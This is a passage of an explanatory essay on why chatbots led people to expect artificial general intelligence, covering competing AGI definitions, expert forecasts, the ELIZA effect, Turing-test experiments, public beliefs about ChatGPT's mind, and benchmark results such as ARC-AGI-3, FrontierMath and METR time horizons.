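# Chatbots and the expectation of artificial general intelligence: investors, consumers and expert estimates of the remaining distance

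## What AGI means and how chatbots came to stand for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or only predicts the shapes of proteins. For decades it interested mainly researchers and novelists. Then in November 2022 the AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could talk to, and many people who tried it thought AGI must be close.

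The reasoning is roughly that chatbots talk like people, and that talking like a person takes something near human-level thinking. On this view, machines with human-level thinking must be close, so the companies that make chatbots are worth backing. Any of these inferences can fail even if the others hold. Fluent talk might come from something other than general ability; people credited even ELIZA, a simple program of the 1960s, with understanding. AGI might be near for reasons that have little to do with conversation. A company could also build AGI and still earn its shareholders a poor return.

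The argument also depends on what "AGI" means. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* (2026), a new-year letter to readers of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes the popular idea as computers that are as intelligent as people and can do most or all knowledge work. That is the writer's impression, not a poll result. Forecasters use other targets, which is partly why their dates differ.

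### From text prediction to chatbots and agents

Current chatbots run on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, split into words and parts of words. At every point in the text, the network assigns a probability to each piece that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next piece more probable. After trillions of these adjustments, the network has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and styles of argument, because they all help it predict the next piece.

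At this stage the model continues documents. Given the line "Write a letter to my landlord about the broken boiler", it may well add "Write a letter to my landlord about the noise", because its training text includes lists of writing exercises. To get replies, developers collect sample requests with good answers and train the model to predict the answers (instruction training). Next, people compare two replies and choose the better one (human feedback). A second network learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model until its replies score well with that network. In recent years developers have also trained models at length on problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and code.

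Developers train chatbots to sound patient and confident by rewarding replies that people like. A model trained only to predict text has much of the same knowledge but hardly any of this manner.

After training, the numbers stop changing. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, described current models as trained and then "frozen" before release, according to Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*. A chatbot can still follow a conversation because its software feeds the earlier exchange back into the model with each new message.

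An agent uses the same kind of model as a chatbot, but a surrounding program gives it a goal and a set of tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code. The model writes an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next action, perhaps hundreds of times. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* contrasts agents, which work through many steps, with traditional chatbots, which do nothing until the next instruction. Errors also matter more in an agent because each step builds on the last, whereas a reader can discard a bad paragraph from a chatbot.

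### Four definitions, and one system that passes some of them

Early ideas of a generally intelligent machine included physical work. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recounts that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, quotes a 1997 definition of AGI as usable in practically any industrial or military operation that otherwise needs human intelligence. The term caught on around the turn of the century among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. Robots, however, continued to struggle with laundry and doorknobs. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions then lost their connection with the physical world,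 and that AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks and later the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

This narrowing helps to explain how chatbots came to stand for AGI. A program that writes essays clearly cannot grease a car, but once AGI meant work at a screen, a chatbot that answered almost any question looked like an early version of it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in the same article, rejects the notion of general intelligence and calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan".

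OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify which humans, how to count "most", or at what price. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the looser phrase "generally smarter than humans". By April 2026 the term had become less prominent. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), used the abbreviation only twice and wrote of putting "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible. heise online, in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), interpreted the document as a shift in focus from the future to the present and to questions of power.

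Hassabis's definition is much more demanding. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, Kantrowitz (2026) asked him about Altman's wish that everyone could agree the industry had already "whooshed by" AGI. Hassabis answered "absolutely not" and objected to turning AGI into a marketing term. He defines it as a system with all human cognitive capabilities, including those of the rare people who produce a new theory of physics or a new genre of art, as well as physical intelligence. When Kantrowitz suggested that this would be superintelligence, Hassabis replied that individual humans such as Einstein had done such work. By October 2026 he had proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system with only the knowledge available up to 1911 would have to derive general relativity independently. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects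 AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes the test and gives his definition as the full range of human cognitive abilities, without including physical intelligence.

The longest-running survey of AI researchers, by the research group AI Impacts, does not use the term AGI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to think of feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human is the qualification. The core sentence of the definition has not changed since the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The researchers also ask about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could carry out every occupation.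 Respondents expect this decades later than HLMI, although the two sound like nearly the same event. In the December 2024 round, the estimates were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported.

Other groups use HLMI for easier targets. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* limits it to cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, applies the term in one place to every task and in another to most professions at the level of a typical human. Language models largely drafted that report under the direction of its human authors. Because definitions vary, a date for HLMI means little unless the definition is given with it.

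The most detailed definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by the standards of 2025, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must outperform that professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and running it may cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour. However, a footnote on the same page gives a different standard, beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

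In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd points out that any definition has to settle which humans to use as the comparison, which tasks count, and how to account for price.

| Definition | Whom the system must match or beat | Tasks | Physical work | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, charter | "Humans", not specified | Most economically valuable work | Not excluded | None |
| Hassabis, to Kantrowitz, January 2026 | The most gifted humans | All cognitive capabilities | Included | None |
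| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Human workers | Every task | Included, on a plain reading | Cheaper than human workers |
| LEAP, Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | 90th-percentile professional | At least 90% in every mainly non-physical occupation | Excluded | Five times the human cost |

A hypothetical system works at a computer for weeks without supervision. It beats nine out of ten professionals on 95% of the tasks in every desk occupation, and its maker sells it to anyone at eight times the cost of the people it would replace. It has no body and has never produced a new scientific theory. If desk work makes up 60% of all economically valuable work, the system outperforms people at 57% of the total (0.95 × 0.60), so it is AGI by OpenAI's definition. It is not AGI by LEAP's definition because it costs too much. If engineers cut the cost to four times the human level, it passes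 LEAP's test, although its abilities have not changed. It still falls short of HLMI because it cannot wire a house and costs more than a worker, and it does not meet Hassabis's definition because it has produced no new theory. A different machine could match Einstein, Mozart and a professional footballer but consume a power station's output. It would meet Hassabis's definition but fail LEAP's and HLMI, which both limit cost.

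None of the four definitions makes holding a conversation sufficient for AGI, or even lists it as a separate requirement. A system that met any of them could presumably talk well, but talking well doesn't prove that a system meets any of them.

Forecasts can also differ because they describe different stages. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability exists inside a company, when widely used products contain it, and when its effects show up in productivity or employment. On their account, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

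### From ChatGPT to autumn 2026

ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, Google and Microsoft launched chatbots, and Anthropic, a rival company, released the first two versions of Claude. Microsoft researchers said that GPT-4 showed "sparks of AGI". Grace and colleagues sent out their survey that autumn, so their respondents had just experienced the first year of public chatbots.

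By late 2025 AI companies were releasing new models very quickly. xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a major model between 17 November and 11 December, and Anthropic and OpenAI each released another within minutes of each other on 5 February 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. Spending ran ahead of income. In April 2026 Altman acknowledged that OpenAI was buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue was relatively small.

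Meanwhile, attention was moving from chatbots to agents. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the best systems in 2023 could complete only AI research tasks that take a person seconds, but by September 2026 they could complete tasks that take experts hours to days. The same paper notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase and OpenAI's research staff were using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. These figures are the companies' own counts, and they measure the amount of work agents did, not its value.

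In October 2026 Hassabis said he expected AGI within two to three years. Tom's Guide attributes his growing confidence partly to agents. The popular argument that AGI is near began with how well chatbots converse, while insiders now base their argument largely on what agents get done, and evidence against one argument does not refute the other.

### How to read a median and a conditional forecast

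A careful forecast of AGI spreads probability over many years. Its median is the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The other half of the probability covers later years and may include the chance that AGI never arrives. The spread matters as much as the median. Grace and colleagues obtained a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 from the same set of answers, and a newspaper could use either figure for a headline.

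To get a single curve from many people, they asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve through the three points, and averaged the curves. The "50% year" is the year the averaged curve reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, stresses that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. AI Futures Project instead takes each forecaster's median year and reports the middle one. The two methods can give different years. Suppose three people put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 80%, 50% and 10%. The middle person's median is 2040, but the average of the three probabilities is 47%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% somewhat after 2040.

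The way the question is asked also changes the answer. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. A 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away by the first group's answers and 34 years away by the second's. The researchers do not know which version is more accurate and weight them equally.

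A conditional forecast states what will happen if something else does. In April and May 2026 the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists by LEAP's definition. If so, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. It would be easy to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the condition has to go back in:

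chance by 2050 = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The same multiplication gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the probability would reach 50% in the late 2050s. These estimates are rough because the expert who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other.

Grace and colleagues also told respondents to assume, when estimating dates for HLMI, that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". They gave no such instruction for the full automation of labour. If a war or a ban halted research for ten years, the 2047 forecast for HLMI would not apply.

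## Why people take fluent conversation for human-level thinking

People credited computers with understanding long before language models existed. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes it as the first chatbot. Users typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a distant computer and got a typed reply.

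### A script that matched keywords

Weizenbaum (1966) explained ELIZA's rules in detail because he hoped readers would stop finding the program impressive once they understood it. ELIZA scans the user's sentence for keywords. Each keyword has templates for cutting a sentence into parts, and each template has rules for building a reply from those parts.

If a user types "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA can match it to a template consisting of any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". This splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The template's rule drops the first part and puts the third between "What makes you think I" and "you", so ELIZA replies "What makes you think I hate you". It would treat "It seems that you flumph me" the same way, because no step depends on what the verb means. If ELIZA finds no keyword, it prints an empty remark or, under certain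 conditions, goes back to something the user typed earlier.

These rules can produce surprisingly good replies. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user says that her father is afraid of everybody, then types "Bullies". ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come to the session. The program had probably found no keyword in "Bullies" and fallen back on an earlier line, but a reader might think it had connected her relationships with the two men.

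Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's script to imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can get away with seeming to know nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum thought ELIZA's users did the same, crediting the program with background knowledge, insight and reasoning that they had supplied themselves. The habit of reading human qualities into simple programs is now called the ELIZA effect.

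The best-known evidence that people credit chatbots with understanding is an anecdote about Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA. In Richard Wallace's retelling, reproduced by Seton Hill University, Weizenbaum told his secretary that he could read all the conversation logs, and she was outraged at the invasion of her privacy. She may not have thought ELIZA understood her, since people might also object to an employer reading their diary. Weizenbaum ran no experiment, so it isn't known how many of his users believed that ELIZA understood what they typed.

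### Turing tests with language models

Researchers have run experiments on whether people can tell a language model from a person. Most follow a game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a replacement for the question "can machines think?". An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the person. If interrogators can't reliably pick out the person, the machine passes. Turing expected passing to take real ability, because the interrogator could ask about chess, mathematics, poetry or almost anything else.

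*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports on games played by 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw the conversations with the human and the chatbot side by side, and had up to five minutes before choosing which was the human. A typical game contained only eight messages. After exclusions, the researchers analysed 1,023 games.

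The machine witnesses were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and a copy of ELIZA. All the language models received a basic prompt, which told them they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. It also included recent news and some facts that the human participants would know. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa received a longer "persona" prompt, which told them to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers chose this persona after testing five prompts and seven models.

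The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human. If they had been guessing, the figure would be about 50%.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
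| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did better than the real people it competed against. The result for LLaMa is less certain. Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if its score is not significantly below 50%, and LLaMa's 45% among undergraduates met that standard. But that score comes from 108 games, which leaves a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so the true figure could be 50% or 37%.

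The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score, but it mainly changed the model's manner. The knowledge and reasoning ability the model had learned in training were the same with either prompt. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that this was probably not the kind of intelligence Turing had in mind. He also said the models could act human when told how, but were much worse at working out how to do so for themselves.

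Jones and Bergen argue that the models couldn't have passed on slang and typing errors alone, because to reach 50% a machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. This is a fair point about the difficulty of the imitation, but it is less convincing as a point about reasoning, which few interrogators tested. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%, but asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

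The interrogators' reasons for their choices also had little to do with intelligence. Many mentioned writing style or how smoothly the conversation went. Some judged ELIZA human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI, and this helps explain how a script from the 1960s did as well as GPT-4o. Others correctly judged a witness human because the witness didn't know something any AI would know. These interrogators thought of AI as polite and well informed, so showing knowledge could count against a witness. A test like this measures how well a machine fits people's idea of a human, and that idea changes as they get used to chatbots.

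Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and conversations of exactly 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use made people better at identifying the human, in the short or the long games.

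Other versions of the test give mixed results:

- **One partner at a time.** *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. They were right in 68% of games overall and in 60% of games against a bot. This version is easier for the machine, because the player has no real person to compare it with.
- **Another language.** The experiment in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) took place in Finnish in May 2026, with OpenAI models as the machine witnesses. The paper's title announces that a model passed. Only 36 people completed the experiment, though, and in so small a group even a fairly large difference between people and machines can go undetected.
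- **Speech.** In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified spoken dialogues. They were right about 84% of the dialogues between a person and a machine, and about 73% of all the dialogues. The systems in that study were still fairly easy to recognise by voice.

A well-prompted language model can pass for a human in a short typed conversation, but this doesn't show that the people it fooled thought they had met a human-level intelligence. They knew that one of their two partners was a machine and misjudged which one. Finding out what people think of a chatbot when they know it is one takes a different kind of study.

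### What people say about ChatGPT's mind

In July 2023 the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed 300 people in the United States about ChatGPT, and two-thirds attributed some degree of consciousness to it. The headline of the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) included the answer "Most people say yes".

The two-thirds figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because it counts everyone who rated ChatGPT above 1 on a scale from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 (clearly does). That includes people who chose 2 or 3 because they didn't want to rule it out.

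Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, put the same question to 410 Americans in July and August 2024. This time 43% chose 1, compared with 33% the year before, and the average answer fell from 26 to 22 on a scale that runs to 100. A majority still allowed for some consciousness in ChatGPT, but half the sample rated it 6 or lower. The researchers suspect that the fall reflects differences between the two samples rather than a real change of mind.

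They also asked people about 20 mental capacities, with questions such as "To what extent do you think ChatGPT is capable of planning?", answered on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). The average was 59 for the ten capacities related to intelligence, such as reasoning, memory and planning, and 12 for the ten related to experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. Most people, then, are fairly willing to credit a chatbot with thinking but very reluctant to credit it with feeling.

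A score of 59 does not mean that people consider ChatGPT 59% as intelligent as a human. The question gives no standard of comparison, so one person may have had a calculator in mind and another a professor. It is also about the present. Someone who answers 90 may expect AGI next year, believe it already exists, or never have heard the term. Only questions about AGI itself can show which is true, such as those in LEAP, which includes a sample of the public.

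#### Does talking to a chatbot cause the belief?

Colombatto and Fleming found in 2023 that people who used ChatGPT more often attributed more consciousness to it. This could mean that conversation creates the impression of a mind, or that people who already have that impression enjoy the conversation more. Experiments can separate these explanations. In one cited by Colombatto and colleagues, reading as few as three answers from ChatGPT raised people's ratings of its mental capacities, so exposure has some effect, at least right away.

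According to *AI models as consciousness attributors*, an earlier survey found that self-reflection and expressions of emotion did more to make a chatbot seem conscious than apparent knowledge did. The same cue could also make a chatbot seem more conscious to some people and less conscious to others. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* lists phrases such as "I might be wrong" among the cues that make a chatbot seem more conscious. Training on human feedback may encourage such phrases if raters prefer a modest or sympathetic tone.

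Even people with technical knowledge can mistake fluent conversation for human-level thinking. In 2022 a Google engineer claimed that LaMDA, one of the company's internal chatbots, was sentient, because it seemed able to discuss emotions, morality and its own awareness. Google and the scientific community rejected the claim.

People can also sound as if they believe more about chatbots than they do. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users regularly ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they say have none. Someone who complains that a chatbot "thinks I'm stupid" may mean it no more literally than someone who says their car "doesn't want to start".

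#### Taking ChatGPT's advice

Behavior can be more informative than self-reports. Colombatto and colleagues asked their 410 participants 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they thought was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had answered the questions earlier. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 63% for the participants' own first answers.

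The advice disagreed with the participant on 39% of questions, and in those cases participants switched 58% of the time. Their final accuracy was also 63%, so they gained almost nothing by switching. They did not become more cautious as the task went on, but they had little chance to, since nobody told them which answers were correct.

People who rated ChatGPT's intelligence more highly were considerably more likely to switch, while those who credited it with more feelings were slightly less likely to. People who attributed more consciousness to it reported trusting it more, but they did not take more of its advice. Unlike most surveys, the study connects a belief about thinking with real behaviour. It can't show that the belief caused the behaviour, because the researchers measured people's beliefs and didn't try to change them. The task was also narrow, and people might weigh a chatbot's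 apparent feelings quite differently when they ask it about a divorce.

### When fluent talk is good evidence

Inferring thought from fluent conversation usually works. Until recently, almost everything that could discuss any subject in well-formed sentences was human. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* suggests that people seem predisposed to take valid sentences as a sign of intelligence, and for most of history this predisposition would rarely have misled them.

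Probability theory shows what has changed. The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

odds of general ability, given fluent talk = earlier odds × (chance of fluent talk with general ability ÷ chance of fluent talk without it)

Suppose someone puts the odds that a certain machine has human-like general ability at 1 to 100, and thinks that 90% of machines with this ability would talk fluently, but only one in a thousand without it would. Fluent talk would then be 900 times as likely from a machine with the ability (0.9 ÷ 0.001), so hearing the machine talk fluently would raise the odds to 9 to 1. Now suppose that engineers learn to train machines directly on human text, so that 90% of machines without general ability talk fluently too. Fluent talk is then equally likely with or without the ability, so hearing it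 should leave the odds at 1 to 100. These numbers are invented, but they show how inferring general ability from fluent talk can be a sensible rule and later stop working without anyone having reasoned badly.

People disagree about how much weaker fluent conversation has become as evidence of general ability, and the answer depends on the topic. Small talk is now weak evidence, because models have so much of it to learn from. A correct solution to a problem that nobody has written about before is much better evidence. The linguist Allyson Ettinger made a similar distinction in WIRED's *What's AGI, and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical?* (2023). She said that a model can become fluent by seeing an enormous amount of language, and that how far it also reasons or understands is a separate research question. When WIRED asked GPT-4 for six-letter words with "k" as the third letter, it gave a list full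 of errors, apologised politely and gave another list full of errors. The apology was as fluent as a correct answer would have been, though GPT-4 is an old model and its errors are weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

On the other side, there is a serious argument that chatbots have something like beliefs and goals. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out that people can predict what ChatGPT will say quite well by treating it as a helpful assistant with beliefs and goals. One explanation is that it has something relevantly similar to both. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued similarly that explaining people by their beliefs and desires works so well because they really have them. The argument is harder to assess for chatbots because developers train them to behave like helpful assistants, so the predictions would succeed whether the training had produced real goals or a very good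 performance of them. Even if the argument is right, having beliefs is a long way from human-level ability, since on most accounts dogs have beliefs too.

The Communications of the ACM column attributes much of the belief that chatbots think like people to the name "artificial intelligence". "Large language model" sounds technical and unfamiliar, whereas people know artificial intelligence from films, where it is usually powerful and strictly logical. According to the column, the name leads customers to expect abilities that the product lacks. Its example is Steven Schwartz, a lawyer who submitted a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented and then asked ChatGPT for copies of the decisions. The explanation is plausible, but the column is an opinion piece and reports no experiment. Researchers could test the explanation by giving two groups the same chatbot under different names.

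### Do people use chatbots because they expect AGI?

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. This total doesn't show how many of them have confidence in AGI, because people may use chatbots for at least three reasons: they find them useful for tasks such as writing letters or fixing code, they are curious about something new, or they believe they are talking to something that thinks as they do. Novelty alone is unlikely to explain so many users nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, although people who have only recently tried it may still be exploring it.

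Comparing people with each other is more informative. If belief in a human-like mind were the main attraction, the people who believe in it most should be the heaviest users. Colombatto and colleagues asked participants in their 2024 study how often they used digital assistants such as Siri, general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and "social AI" such as Replika, which offers companionship. Heavier users of social AI attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT, but after controlling for the other two kinds of use, the researchers found no such link for general chatbots.

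This differs from the 2023 survey, in which people who used ChatGPT more attributed more consciousness to it. The two surveys had different samples and asked different questions about use. Companion apps may also account for part of the earlier result, since some people use both kinds of product. The 2024 figures suggest that belief in a conscious machine matters for people who want company and has little to do with how often people use an ordinary chatbot. Median use was about once a week for chatbots and never for social AI.

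However, the comparison relates chatbot use to beliefs about consciousness, not intelligence, which is much closer to what people mean by AGI. The advice experiment suggests that perceived intelligence affects how far people rely on a chatbot's answers, but it does not show whether perceived intelligence also affects how often they open the app.

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that people who know less about AI are typically more receptive to it. They saw this pattern in data from several countries and in six further studies. In four surveys, however, people expected those who know more about AI to be keener on it.

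Tully and colleagues found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it, apparently because they are more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe when it does something that seems to need human qualities. Differences in how capable or ethical people thought AI was, or in how much they feared its effect on humanity, did not explain the result. They also found that the pattern changes for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities.

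This counts against a simple version of the claim that AGI expectations drive consumer use. If people who know little about AI signed up because they thought it nearly as capable as a human, they should rate its capability higher, and that should account for their enthusiasm. But the study explains a difference between two groups, not why people in general use AI. If everyone used it partly because they thought it was capable, the difference between the groups would look the same. Awe also overlaps with the other explanations. Like novelty, it can fade, as when an audience learns how a magic trick works. It also depends on seeing a machine do something people thought only humans could do, which is close to the first step in the popular argument for AGI.

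Businesses have a reason to keep AI seeming magical. Tully and colleagues conclude that explaining how AI works could make it less appealing, and that companies might gain by aiming products at people who know less about it. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns that stressing the magic may lead consumers to overestimate what AI can do. In that case, the exaggerated belief would be partly a result of marketing and not the original reason for buying.

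A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether expectations of AGI drive chatbot use. Researchers could give several thousand new users the same chatbot, tell a random half that many experts think AGI is close and the rest that many experts think it is far off, and record how much each group uses it over the following months. If both groups used it equally, expectations of AGI would have little effect on use. Recording what people used it for would help separate usefulness from curiosity, because someone who relies on it for invoices every Monday probably does so because it is useful.

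## What tests of current systems show, and what critics say is missing

Researchers have tested whether the systems behind chatbots have the abilities that their conversation suggests. In 2026 the best systems solved almost everything in some tests that had looked out of reach a year earlier, but failed most of the jobs in a test built from ordinary paid work. Much of the disagreement about whether AGI has arrived comes from how people weigh these two kinds of result.

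### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so a player has to experiment, work out the aim and plan how to reach it. They require no knowledge beyond basic ideas such as what an object is. Before launch, the foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve every game. For each level, it set the human baseline at the median number of actions among those who finished.

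A language model needs a surrounding program, called a harness, to play ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. It scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI built for managing long conversations.

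The scores differ mainly because of memory. A model like Astra generates hidden reasoning before it acts. The Standard harness doesn't keep this reasoning, so only the model's notes to itself carry over to later moves, and the model may have to repeat reasoning it did a few moves earlier. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the reasoning and condenses older material when the record gets too long, a step called compaction.

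Keeping the record helped Astra more than extra reasoning did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points more than its best result on the Standard one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, solved all six once its reasoning carried over.

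The Standard score is better for comparing companies, while the Provider Adapter score shows what a model can do with its maker's own software. Many news reports mixed them up by comparing Astra's Provider Adapter score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard score of 7.8%. Astra's Standard score was 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

### Research mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for the research group Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. When the test appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported a score of 98% for the model. Epoch AI had by then corrected errors in the test and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores are not for exactly the same set of problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra later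 solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

This result is hard to explain if chatbots only repeat what they have read. But developers train models at length on mathematics with checkable answers. FrontierMath also supplies the questions, whereas mathematicians have to decide which questions are worth asking. The result is strong evidence of reasoning in mathematics, but much weaker evidence of ability in fields where answers cannot be checked automatically.

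### How long a task a model can complete

METR measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Skilled people first do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which this chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

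In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the 50% horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late that year. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because a model that succeeds at nearly all of them would fail half the time only on longer tasks, for which METR has little or no data.

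Half the time is not good enough for most work, so METR also calculates an 80% horizon. Suppose that doubling the length of a task halves a model's odds of success. The odds are 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon and 4 to 1 at the 80% horizon, so the task has to be two halvings shorter:

80% horizon = 50% horizon ÷ 4

On that assumption, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of four hours. The real ratio depends on how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling about every four months, so growth has also been rapid for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

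### Paid remote work

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly for paying clients. The projects included animated advertisements, architectural plans, product designs and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compared its work with the professional's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the agent's work was at least as good and a reasonable client would have accepted it.

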